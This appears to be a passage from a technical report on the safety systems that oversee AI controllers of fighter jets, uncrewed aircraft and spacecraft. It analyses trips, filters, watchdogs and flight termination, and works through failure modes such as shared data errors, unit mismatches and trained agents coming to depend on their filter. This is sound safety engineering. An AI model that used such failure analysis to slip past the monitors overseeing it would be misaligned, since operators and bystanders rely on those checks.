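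3. The filter calculates that the jet needs 60²/(2 × 6) = 300 ft to stop closing, so it starts to slow the jet at 500 ft. If it works, the jet stops closing at 200 ft.
4. If the filter detects its own failure, it sends an error signal, and the selector gives control to the safety pilot. If it fails without detecting anything, the trip system does not act either, because the jet's speed, load and angle of attack are all normal.
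5. The safety pilot sees at 500 ft that the jet is not slowing. With a two-second reaction, the pilot can stop the approach at 80 ft. With a three-second reaction, the figure is 20 ft, less than half the length of an F-16, so two jets in line would already have collided. The pilot could avoid this by turning or descending away.
6. The control room has about 7.5 seconds between the 500 ft point and a collision. If the test conductor needs five of them to notice the problem and warn the pilot, only 200 ft remain, which is too little to stop the approach by braking.

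Reserved airspace would not prevent this collision, though it would keep other people away from the wreckage.

The filter in this example leaves the pilot almost no time because it acts only at the last safe moment. If it started to slow the jet at 680 ft, a pilot who noticed its failure and reacted within three seconds could still keep the 200 ft separation. However, it would also interfere more with approaches that the network was about to handle correctly. The trips involve the same trade-off. Hobbs and colleagues ask how much room the filter must leave to keep the trip system from constantly ending tests.

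### Faults that defeat several layers

The network, the filter and the trip system all receive the same position data, so an error in it affects all three. If both jets fly at about 600 ft/s and the wingman's own position is half a second older than the lead's, the lead appears 300 ft farther ahead than it is. The filter would then start braking at an apparent 500 ft, when the true distance was 200 ft and the jet needed 300 ft to stop closing. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the parts to run on the same clock and the lead to sample all its data at the same moment.

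The control room would see the same false distance, because it relies on data from the aircraft. The safety pilot can also look out of the window, which Hobbs and colleagues count on as an independent check. They want the pilot to end the test after losing sight of the lead aircraft for too long. Their plan puts the safety pilot in the X-62A's front seat, reversing the aircraft's original arrangement.

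A mismatch in units could get past the filter in another way. If the filter sends a speed of 600 in feet per second and the selector reads it as knots, the wingman will accelerate towards the lead. When the filter responds with a lower number, the selector will misread that too. The X-62A's safety trip would disconnect the software at 440 knots, but a wingman accelerating at 6 ft/s² would have gained about 1,700 ft on the lead by then, enough to hit it from 1,000 ft behind.

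Protective layers can also interfere with each other. If the filter needs 7 g to avoid the lead aircraft, a trip set at 6.8 g will disconnect the filter halfway through the maneuver. The pilot then takes over a jet that is close to another aircraft and still turning hard. The filter therefore has to stay within the trip limits.

The pilot's request for control also passes through the trip system, so a fault there might disable both the automatic and the manual disconnection. Hobbs and colleagues require the selector to give the pilot control if it develops a fault or stops receiving the filter's commands. They also suggest two to four separate paths for the pilot's control inputs.

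### VENOM adds a switch to a standard F-16

Whereas the X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft, VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) turns ordinary F-16s into testbeds for AI agents. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that flights began in June 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to verify that the aircraft worked with its new equipment. About a month later, an agent began flying the aircraft while pilots in the cockpit monitored it. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that the first modifications had begun two years earlier.

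The pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) says the kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. That should make the kit easier to install on more aircraft. If the agent's commands pass through the standard flight control software, the F-16's normal limits on load and angle of attack should still apply.

Those limits allow about 9 g, however, and the X-62A disconnects an agent at 6.8 g. A hard turn can incapacitate the person who is supposed to flip the switch. The student pilot who passed out over Arizona in 2016 could not have flipped a switch. Hobbs and colleagues also list loss of consciousness among the ways a pilot's protection can fail. DARPA's announcement mentions neither an automatic trip, which would cover this case, nor Auto GCAS, which would help if the jet then dived at the ground.

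DARPA says the switch "ensures a safe, reliable environment" for the tests, but the announcement includes no flight or takeover counts to support this. The documented safeguards are the switch, the unchanged software and the pilot.

DARPA plans to use VENOM to test several agents together in combat beyond visual range. Search expects the agents to use the F-16's operational sensors, which can mislead an agent in ways the X-62A's dogfights did not test. A radar warning receiver can report threats that do not exist, and an infrared sensor can lose an aircraft against the sky. Without GPS, inertial navigation can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, a jet could be 0.4 nautical miles outside its boundary after 30 minutes while the agent, the monitor and the pilot's display all had it inside.

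### Separate software on the Gripen E

Saab made its first AI-controlled flights on an ordinary Gripen E, its newest fighter, over the Baltic Sea between May 28 and June 3, 2025. The defense company Helsing supplied the AI agent, Centaur, and trained it by reinforcement learning. According to Helsing (2025), the pilot switched Centaur on, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Helsing and ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) both report that Centaur maneuvered the aircraft but only cued the pilot to fire.

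Saab had decided against a separate computer for the agent. In Janes, Johan Segertoft, the head of Saab's Gripen business, describes putting Helsing's software into "the heart of the Gripen". Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* explains that the aircraft separates flight-critical software from mission software. Engineers could therefore install and change the agent without affecting the flight-critical software's certification. Integration began in March 2025, and the first flight followed about eight weeks later.

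This separation can keep a crash in the agent's software from disabling the flight controls. It does not make the agent's commands safe, because a turn towards another aircraft can be within every flight limit. Nilsson (2025), who heads Saab's advanced programs, describes a scenario that required each aircraft to stay inside a predefined combat area. An agent can learn such a rule, but a monitor or a pilot still has to enforce it if the agent fails.

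Combat beyond visual range gives a safety pilot more time to react than a dogfight does. Two jets 40 km apart and closing at 600 m/s have over a minute before they could meet. But the pilot cannot see an opponent 40 km away and so depends on the same sensors and data links that may be giving the agent false data.

Accounts of the flights differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two flights were conducted "via a simulator", and that in the third, against a crewed Gripen D, a pilot followed Centaur's commands. Saab and Helsing describe three real flights in which Centaur controlled the Gripen. Their version is more likely to be right, since one of Saab's test pilots flew with the agent. The first two flights may have used simulated opponents, which would explain part of the discrepancy. The difference matters for safety because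 a pilot who carries out each command can refuse a bad one before it takes effect, while a pilot who monitors the agent can only interrupt it afterwards.

European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025) reports that keeping the agent separate from the flight control software lets Saab fly it without an experimental aircraft and outside military test ranges. The flights support the first claim well. The second is harder to accept on safety grounds, because software separation does not replace reserved airspace, which protects outsiders even if the agent and the pilot both make mistakes.

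In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown an AI agent of its own. The agent controlled a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range trials, according to *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026). *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) describes it as one of a family of agents from the company's Advanced Programs unit. Saab has now flown agents from two developers on the same type of aircraft, which supports its claim that it can change this software easily.

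For flights outside a test range, Calspan offers crewed Learjets as substitutes for uncrewed aircraft in the national airspace (*Autonomy, AI, & Remotely Piloted Aircraft*). Its pilots can override the customer's software.

The table compares the safeguards that the operators of these aircraft have described. VENOM and the Gripen E may also have automatic monitors that their operators have not publicized.

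| Testbed | What can disconnect the agent | What the agent's developers leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A | Automatic trips or the safety pilot | The F-16's own flight control computer |
| Calspan Learjet | Automatic trips or the safety pilot | The Learjet's original controls |
| VENOM F-16 | The pilot's switch | The F-16's core software |
| Gripen E | The safety pilot | Flight-critical software |

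### Without a pilot aboard

The Air Force began flying AI agents on an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A, in 2023. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft program is now developing uncrewed jets to accompany crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed later that year. Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A had made its first fully autonomous flight by October 2026, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). Weeks earlier, Air Force officials had announced plans to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

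A pilot on the ground can take over some of the safety pilot's work, but sees only what the aircraft transmits. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s travels 400 m during a two-second delay. If the radio link fails, the ground pilot can no longer intervene.

Onboard software can take control of an aircraft without a link to the ground. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed a watchdog called TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments), which monitors the autonomy under test and takes control from it when the aircraft breaks a preset limit. TACE works like a safety trip, but because there is no pilot to take over, it also needs a safe maneuver to fly next.

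Circling is one option. At 200 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, a jet flies a circle with a radius of about 4.1 km, so the watchdog would need clear airspace more than 8 km across and would have to intervene early enough for the jet to reach it. It would also need accurate position data and a working autopilot.

Other parts of the safety pilot's job are harder to automate. In Have Leash, the filter had no information about jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so the pilot had to watch for it. Without a pilot, engineers would have to add a jet wash limit to the filter and decide how long the aircraft may spend crossing that air. They could also remove g limits that exist only to protect the crew.

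### The YFQ-42A crash

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design for the prototype.

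General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the YFQ-42A crash together, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The company then changed the software, and technical authorities approved the change. Flights resumed on May 20 (Defense One, 2026), 44 days after the crash.

An autopilot uses weight and center of gravity to work out how much lift the aircraft needs and how it will respond to its controls. If the true weight were 20 percent above the autopilot's figure, the stall speed would be about 10 percent higher than the autopilot calculated, because stall speed rises with the square root of weight. If the center of gravity were farther back than the autopilot assumed, the aircraft would be less stable and its nose would respond more sharply. General Atomics did not say how large the error was or in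 which direction.

The company's explanation places the fault in the autopilot and does not involve an AI agent. The autopilot normally carries out an agent's commands and would also have to carry out a watchdog's, so a watchdog that took control from the mission software and gave it to the same autopilot would not have removed the fault.

A separate monitor might catch such an error during the takeoff run by calculating the aircraft's mass from its net forward force and acceleration. If the force is 20,000 newtons, an acceleration of 4 m/s² means a mass of about 5,000 kg, while 3.3 m/s² means about 6,000 kg. If the autopilot's mass figure were far from the result, the monitor could stop the takeoff while the aircraft was still on the runway. The monitor would need its own estimates of thrust and acceleration, and this check would not reveal an error in the center of gravity.

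On the day of the crash, a General Atomics spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended" (*Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026). The statement does not name the safeguards, which may have been only a remote airport and an area clear of people. The lack of injuries supports the claim for safeguards of that kind, but it is not evidence that an onboard monitor or a flight termination system acted.

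### Ending the flight of a large jet

Safeguard cut the motors of small drones, which then fell within about 17 m. A jet needs far more room. With only its engine shut down, a jet with a glide ratio of 10 could travel 60 km from a height of 6,000 m, so the termination system may also have to force the control surfaces to extreme positions, as with a fixed-wing drone.

Even then, the jet keeps its forward speed. By the simple formula used earlier for multirotors, an aircraft at 6,000 m and 250 m/s would travel

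250 × √(2 × 6,000 / 9.81) ≈ 8.7 km

before it hit the ground. If an operator took five seconds to decide, it would travel another 1.25 km. The operator would therefore have to act about 10 km before the edge of the safe area. Drag would shorten the fall, but the aircraft might also break up and scatter debris.

Termination offers much less protection just after takeoff. At a height of 100 m and a speed of 100 m/s, the same formula gives a fall of 4.5 seconds and a distance of about 450 m. An operator who needed five seconds to react to a sudden dive would be too late to affect where the aircraft came down. Safety on the ground then depends on the test team having kept people away from the departure path.

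Designers must also choose what happens when the termination system loses its radio link. Ending the flight at once can destroy a working aircraft because of a brief interruption, but if the system waits for a command, it cannot stop a runaway aircraft that has flown out of range. A compromise is to let the aircraft fly home on a planned route and end the flight only if it approaches a boundary. This requires a position source that does not share the autopilot's errors.

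Weapons tests also require airspace for the missile. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that a YFQ-42A in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target. Because the target was digital, the test team did not have to put a real aircraft in front of the missile.

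## Learned controllers for spacecraft inspection and docking, 2021 to 2026

A satellite has no safety pilot, and ground operators may be able to command it for only a few minutes at a time, so its safeguards have to work without human help. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) studied runtime assurance for two tasks in which a small spacecraft, the *deputy*, operates close to another, the *chief*. In docking, the deputy approaches the chief until the two can join, and in inspection it moves around the chief to view its surface from all sides.

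Nearly all of this work ran in simulation, with some laboratory tests. Learned controllers have run in space since 2025, but on simpler tasks: moving a robot inside the International Space Station and turning satellites to face a chosen direction. None of the three controllers described below steered one satellite around another.

### How a deputy moves around a chief

Engineers measure the deputy's position from the chief. The x axis points away from the Earth, y points along the chief's direction of travel, and z is at right angles to both. If the chief's orbit is circular and the deputy is close to it, the deputy's motion follows the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations:

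d²x/dt² = 3n²x + 2n(dy/dt) + F_x/m

d²y/dt² = −2n(dx/dt) + F_y/m

d²z/dt² = −n²z + F_z/m

Here F is the thrust along each axis, m is the deputy's mass, and n is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* uses n = 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit every 102 minutes, and a 12 kg deputy with up to 1 newton of thrust along each axis.

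Under these equations, the deputy cannot simply stop as a backup maneuver, because it will drift. If it stops 100 m above the chief and turns off its thrusters, ten minutes later it will be about 155 m above the chief and 23 m behind it. But if it is moving backwards at 0.2 m/s relative to the chief when the thrusters shut off, it will trace a closed ellipse around the chief once per orbit without using fuel. AFRL's designs use such ellipses as parking orbits for the backup controller.

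### Limits on distance, speed, sunlight and fuel

Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, set these limits for a group of deputies inspecting one chief:

| Limit | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Centers at least 10 m apart | Avoid collisions |
| Approach speed | 0.2 m/s, plus 0.002 m/s per meter of distance | Reduce the danger from a fault near the chief |
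| Sun angle | Sensor at least 30 degrees from the Sun | Avoid blinding the sensor |
| Range | Within 1,000 m of the chief | Stay on the task |
| Drift | No collision during 500 seconds without thrust | Survive a loss of power |
| Top speed | 1 m/s along each axis | Avoid aggressive maneuvers |
| Fuel | Speed changes totaling 20 m/s | Save fuel |

Full thrust along one axis would use up the fuel allowance in four minutes.

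The docking study allowed higher speeds. At a distance d, its limit was

v ≤ 0.2 + 4nd.

This gives a speed limit of 4.3 m/s at 1,000 m and 0.61 m/s at 100 m. The inspection study used 2n instead of 4n, which lowers the limit at 100 m to 0.41 m/s. A deputy at that distance could be moving at about 3.7 m/s and still brake in time to avoid a collision, so the limit leaves a large margin for faults.

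A speed limit works only if the thrusters are strong enough to enforce it. The docking study's proof that they are strong enough compares thrust with the required acceleration but leaves out the deputy's mass. At 10 km, the greatest distance the study considers, the formula requires 0.29 m/s², but 1 newton of thrust accelerates the 12 kg deputy at only 0.083 m/s². The simulated deputy still stayed within the limit, partly because a separate cap of 10 m/s along each axis kept it well below the speeds in the proof. The inspection study included the mass, and its lower speeds need only about a tenth of the available thrust.

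Because the deputy's sensor always points at the chief, the Sun limit also keeps the deputy out of a cone on the side of the chief facing away from the Sun. The cone turns once per orbit. At 500 m from the chief, its center line moves at about 0.5 m/s, so the cone can sweep over a deputy that has not moved.

### Four designs on one simulated docking

The docking study compared four designs, each pairing explicit or implicit monitoring with switching or optimization. The primary controller was conventional and ignored the limits. The deputy started almost 10 km from the chief. The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest design.

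| Design | Computing time | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1 | Held the deputy at the limit |
| Explicit optimization | 3.3 | Began to act before the limit |
| Implicit switching | 11.3 | Chattered between the two controllers |
| Implicit optimization | 13.3 | Looked the same as explicit optimization |

All four designs kept the deputy within its speed limits. The implicit designs took longer to run because they simulated the backup maneuver in every cycle, even though each simulation covered only five seconds. Five seconds was enough to enforce speed limits, but checking for collisions would require a much longer simulation, because a deputy moving at 4.3 m/s takes about 52 seconds to stop.

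The study recommends explicit monitoring where engineers can define the safe region, and optimization where the computer is fast enough. It also proposes backups for the filter. If the filter fails or an operator wants to pause, a latched switch sends the deputy to a parking orbit. The last resort is the "sun safe mode" that many spacecraft already have, which points the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at the Earth.

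### How the optimizing filter chooses a thrust

To see how the optimizing filter finds the closest permitted command, take a deputy heading straight for the chief under the docking speed limit, and ignore the small orbital terms. The safety margin is h = 0.2 + 4nd − v. If a is the acceleration towards the chief, the filter's condition dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 becomes

a ≤ α(h) − 4nv.

Suppose α(h) is 0.05h, the deputy is 100 m away, and the primary controller requests the full 1 newton towards the chief. At 0.4 m/s, the filter cuts the thrust to about 0.11 newtons. At 0.6 m/s, just below the speed limit of 0.61 m/s, it brakes with about 0.02 newtons instead.

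Each additional limit adds an inequality. Together the inequalities rule out some of the possible thrusts, and the filter picks the nearest one that remains. If they rule out every thrust, none remains for the filter to pick.

Dunlap and colleagues tested two runtime assurance designs on five simulated deputy spacecraft. In one, a central filter adjusted all five deputies' commands together. In the other, each deputy had its own filter and could detect the others' positions and speeds but not their commands. Both designs kept the deputies within every limit for 3,000 seconds, against a controller designed to break those limits.

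The team then ran 2,000 other starting conditions for 500 seconds each. The central filter succeeded in all 2,000, but the separate filters failed in about 181. Every failure involved a rule that a deputy must not face the Sun if it turns to look at another deputy. Without that rule, the separate filters also succeeded every time. Each filter's calculations relied on its neighbor being able to accelerate as hard as possible to help, but the neighbor might be using its thrust to satisfy a different limit.

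These 2,000 runs had no primary controller, so they tested difficult starting positions rather than bad commands. A central filter also needs reliable communication with every deputy, which was assumed in the simulation.

The optimizing filter cannot enforce the fuel limit because it needs fuel to enforce all the others, so Dunlap and colleagues used a latched switch. It predicts how much fuel the deputy needs to reach a parking orbit and takes over while enough remains. In a 7,000-second simulation, a controller designed to waste fuel ran until the switch took over, and the deputy then circled the chief without using any more fuel. The parking orbit prevents a collision with the chief, but it does not guarantee that the deputy stays within the other limits, such as the Sun angle.

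### Agents that learn to rely on the filter

A filter can also run while an agent is still learning. This prevents dangerous experiments on real hardware, but the agent may learn that dangerous commands are harmless. For example, if the agent commands full thrust towards the chief and the filter brakes instead, the simplest training setup records the agent's command alongside the safe result, without recording that the filter intervened.

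Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to measure this effect. The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock in two or three dimensions. The study compared two learning algorithms, the four filter designs, and five ways of training:

- No filter and no penalty for breaking limits.
- No filter, but a penalty for breaking limits.
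- A filter with no penalty.
- A filter with a penalty each time it intervened.
- A filter whose corrected command replaced the agent's own in the training data.

The team repeated each combination with ten random starting points, because chance has a large effect on what an agent learns. They tested each trained agent 100 times, with the filter on and with it off. To dock, an agent had to come within 20 m of the chief at no more than 0.2 m/s. The table shows the success rates for agents trained with an implicit switching filter and PPO, a common learning algorithm.

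| Task and training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, penalty | 89% | 92% |

In the two-dimensional tests, many agents had come to depend on the filter and performed worse without it. Training with the penalty reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. In the three-dimensional tests, agents trained with the penalty performed equally well with or without the filter, as did all the pendulum agents. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that agents "sometimes" become dependent, and that chance partly determines which ones do.

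The size of the penalty may matter too. The agent received 1 point for docking and lost 0.001 points for each intervention, so it could rely on the filter for 100 steps and lose only 0.1 points. The team left tests of larger penalties to future work.

Training without a filter and penalizing violations gave the most consistent results. This is practical in simulation, where a crash does no damage. For training that must stay safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend combining a filter with a penalty. They found explicit switching the best filter design for this because it intervenes only at the last moment, leaving the agent more room to explore.

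An agent that depends on its filter can still fly safely while the filter works, but if the filter fails, the agent must fly without ever having learned to slow down by itself. Even a working filter does not guarantee a successful docking, because its speed limit at 20 m is still 0.24 m/s, which counts as a crash in the docking test.

### The STARS program: inspection agents, operators and drones

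AFRL combined these lines of research in a three-year program, which Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (STARS). The paper overstates the evidence from the training study when it says that agents will become dependent on the filter unless the scoring discourages it. In that study, the agents that docked in three dimensions without a penalty lost only 6 percentage points when the filter was off.

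The program's agents first learned to inspect a chief spacecraft by moving around it while their sensors automatically pointed at it. A point on the chief counted as inspected if it was in view and in sunlight. Later agents controlled both position and orientation (six degrees of freedom), and others worked in groups.

In one design for a group of spacecraft, an upper network chose each deputy's next viewpoint and a lower network flew the deputy there. When the viewpoints were less than 250 m apart and the deputies' paths were likely to cross, a collision was practically certain. Training had not taught the agents to avoid each other in those cases, so they would need a filter or better-chosen viewpoints to prevent collisions.

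The team also worked with researchers at Stanford to prove two properties of a small docking network directly. If the deputy started anywhere in a bounded region, it would eventually dock, and it would never arrive too fast. The proof covered only motion in two dimensions.

The program also designed an interface for satellite operators. The team found that operators could direct the filter more easily than the network, because each limit has a clear meaning and an adjustable value. In the prototype, operators can rank the limits, change their values or turn them off, and a timeline shows when and why the filter intervened. An operator can also remove a protection by mistake. The team had not yet tested the interface's effectiveness with operators.

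AFRL built a laboratory where small drones imitate satellites. A computer simulates orbital motion, scales it down to the size of the room, and makes the drones follow it. This exposes the agents and filters to real delays and position errors. Scaling magnifies the position errors. If 1 m in the room represents 1,000 m in space, a 1 cm drift becomes 10 m in the simulated orbit, which equals the minimum separation between spacecraft. The orbital motion is still simulated, and the tests do not cover a satellite's thrusters because the drones use propellers.

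### Can a space processor keep up?

Processors that withstand radiation are usually slower than current commercial ones. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed an inspection network and several optimizing filters on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant processor, in a bench test with no vehicle attached. They estimated that the controller would need to run at most ten times a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per cycle.

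The network was never the problem. It typically took under 1.5 milliseconds on the commercial boards and about 0.025 on the radiation-tolerant processor, where the team used faster C++ code instead of Python. The filters varied much more. These are results for the filter alone on the radiation-tolerant processor:

| Optimizing filter | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
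| Implicit, simulating the backup in 1-second steps | 5.6 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Discrete, predicting 10 seconds ahead | 8.8 ms | 60,000 ms |

The discrete filter predicts the state at the next time step, which makes its inequalities nonlinear and harder to solve. In some cases its solver was still searching after 60 seconds, when the team stopped it. A deputy moving at 1 m/s would have traveled 60 m in that time without a new safe command. The typical time doesn't reflect these cases because it averages only the middle half of the results. The ordinary average for the same test was 317 milliseconds.

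Dunlap and colleagues concluded that every design except the discrete one could run ten times a second when starting from states known to be safe. From other states, the explicit filter took up to 148 milliseconds on one commercial board, and the implicit filter took up to 543 milliseconds on another. Such delays were rare, but a filter is most likely to face an unsafe state when something has already gone wrong. The team did not test the radiation-hardened processors that suit long missions in high orbits.

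### A learned controller inside the space station

On May 27, 2025, a learned controller flew Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot about 30 cm wide that uses fans to move through the air inside the space station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) write that the experiment, named APIARY, was to their knowledge the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space. The controller, a neural network, replaced Astrobee's normal one and commanded force and torque directly.

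The team at the US Naval Research Laboratory trained the network in simulation with varied goals and, in some experiments, varied masses. They then tested it in NASA's simulator and on a robot floating on air bearings over a granite table. In both settings it drifted sideways and turned more than the normal controller did, but in the table test it stayed within Astrobee's limits for success.

The flight test lasted about seven minutes and covered eight maneuvers, including undocking, two 20-degree turns and a half-meter move. On the first attempt to redock, the robot's position error exceeded the threshold set for the network. The software automatically switched to the normal controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the network docked the robot while the ground had no signal from it.

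The switch to the backup worked after an unplanned failure. However, the robot had room to hold still, and the switch was triggered by an error that had already grown, not by a predicted collision. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause but suspect that Astrobee's position estimate was wrong. The backup was Astrobee's normal controller, which uses the same position estimates, so a larger error could have disrupted it too.

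### A Safety Cage that turns the controller off

InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite built by universities in Würzburg and Berlin, reached orbit in January 2025. On October 30 that year, a neural network turned it to a commanded direction by controlling three reaction wheels, which rotate the satellite by spinning in the opposite direction. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) call this the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit in their paper *LeLaR*.

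InnoCube's runtime assurance, called the Safety Cage, keeps the network's commands within limits on wheel speed and torque. A separate software module checks the satellite's measurements and turns off the network if they break a limit, such as a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second about any axis. The satellite then idles, sending no commands to its actuators, and later turns the wheels off. Operators must reset it before the next experiment. They also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

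The wheel speed limits restrict how fast the satellite can turn, even if the network commands full torque. From rest, spinning a wheel up to its limit of 1,500 rpm would turn the satellite at about 12 degrees per second around either of its short axes. Around the long axis, the limit of 700 rpm would allow about 24 degrees per second, so the satellite also needs the check on its rotation rate.

Doing nothing is a safe backup for InnoCube because the solar panels on its four long sides collect enough power even while it tumbles. A deputy that did nothing near another spacecraft would keep drifting and could hit it. The 500-second drift limit in AFRL's inspection study addresses this by keeping the deputy on paths where a loss of thrust would not soon cause a collision.

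The engineers tightened InnoCube's limits after training the first network. That network still brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target in 114 seconds while the Safety Cage restricted its commands. The team then trained it further, with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the shutdown limit. On December 17, the new version completed seven maneuvers in a row, settling in 44 to 96 seconds. It also worked with wheels that sometimes did not respond for up to 20 seconds after starting, a fault that its training had not included.

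Djebko and colleagues measured these errors using only the satellite's gyroscopes, so the results would not reveal a slow drift in the gyroscopes. The Safety Cage and the network run in the same attitude control software, so a fault in their shared computer could affect both.

### Staged tests before a third flight

A third learned controller, which Hobbs and colleagues describe in their framework for testing spacecraft autonomy, flew on a satellite about twice InnoCube's size. The network chose which way the satellite should face, and the normal attitude controller turned it that way. The sensor was supposed to point within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

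The team tested the network in stages:

1. Thousands of runs in a simple simulation.
2. Ten runs on the flight processor, connected to a more detailed simulation.
3. Eight runs that added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board.
4. A test in orbit.

At every stage, the network's commands changed the simulated satellite's motion, which changed the network's next input. Many conventional tests replay recorded data instead, so they cannot show where a series of decisions leads. The second stage revealed an error in how the software calculated directions, and that the network was sending new commands before the satellite had settled.

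In orbit, the Sun moved close to the target direction, and the network turned the sensor away to keep it at a safe angle from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the sensor was more than 30 degrees off target. A *watchdog*, a statistical model that predicts performance from the network's internal values, had shown performance declining from about 900 seconds. That would have given operators nearly six minutes' warning, but this was a single event, and a watchdog cannot intervene.

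The simulations closely matched the flight, with attitude differences mostly under 5 degrees. The team made these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The close match supports the accuracy of the models, but a prediction made before the flight would have been less exact.

Hobbs and colleagues do not report how well the satellite's runtime assurance performed, which they leave to a later paper. They credit the network itself with avoiding the Sun. The network chose directions rather than wheel torques, so a safeguard at that level could not use the optimizing filter from the docking studies. Such a safeguard would have to switch controllers or change the network's goal. Both approaches tend to intervene earlier than necessary, and neither can directly enforce torque limits.

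## What the flight records can and cannot show

Most of the flights in these programs ended without an accident. People may take this record as evidence for three separate claims: that the agent is safe, that the safety system works, and that the team ran the test safely. The same event can support one of these claims and weaken another. If an agent dives towards its altitude floor and a safety trip stops the dive in time, the event is evidence that the safety system works but also evidence against the agent's safety.

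| Claim | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent is safe | Hours flown by one version of the agent in conditions like those of its intended use, and how often it needed correcting |
| The safety system works | The number of times it needed to act, and what it did each time |
| The team ran the test safely | Injuries, damage, near misses and pilot takeovers on every flight |

The published evidence is strongest for the last claim. The Air Current describes the conditions in which AI controlled the X-62A as "tightly constrained". An agent that would be dangerous on its own can fly a low-risk test under such conditions, so the absence of accidents is weak evidence that the agent itself is safe.

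### How high the failure rate could still be

Suppose that every flight has the same probability p of a failure, and that the outcome of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

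The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the 21 flights of DARPA's dogfighting program, the bound is 13 percent per flight, assuming none of them had that kind of failure. An agent that failed on one flight in 50 would have about a 65 percent chance of completing 21 flights without failing.

The 95 percent means that if the true rate were above 13 percent, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 13 percent.

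If accidents occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ therefore takes about 3/λ accident-free hours. For a rate of one accident per 100,000 hours, that is about 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. If one accident occurred, the requirement would rise to about 474,000 hours.

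### When the software changes between flights

These calculations assume that the same agent flew every time, but DARPA's teams changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights. If every flight had used an entirely new agent, each agent's record would be a single flight. For n = 1, the formula gives a bound of 95 percent, which is almost uninformative.

The real case is in between, because successive versions share code and training. But engineers cannot assume that a revised network is at least as safe as the old one, since training that corrects one fault can introduce another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software.

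The X-62A's trip system stays the same when the agent changes, so flights with different agents can all add to the evidence about it. A new agent may still approach the limits in ways that earlier ones did not.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In the early 1990s, NASA Langley researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not demonstrate the reliability that life-critical systems need. They argued that improvements in reliability as developers correct successive versions could not demonstrate it either.

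Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would fail, on average, once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

Reliability growth models predict the failure rate of the latest version from the falling rates of earlier ones. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after programmers removed the first bug to less than 0.08 percent after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

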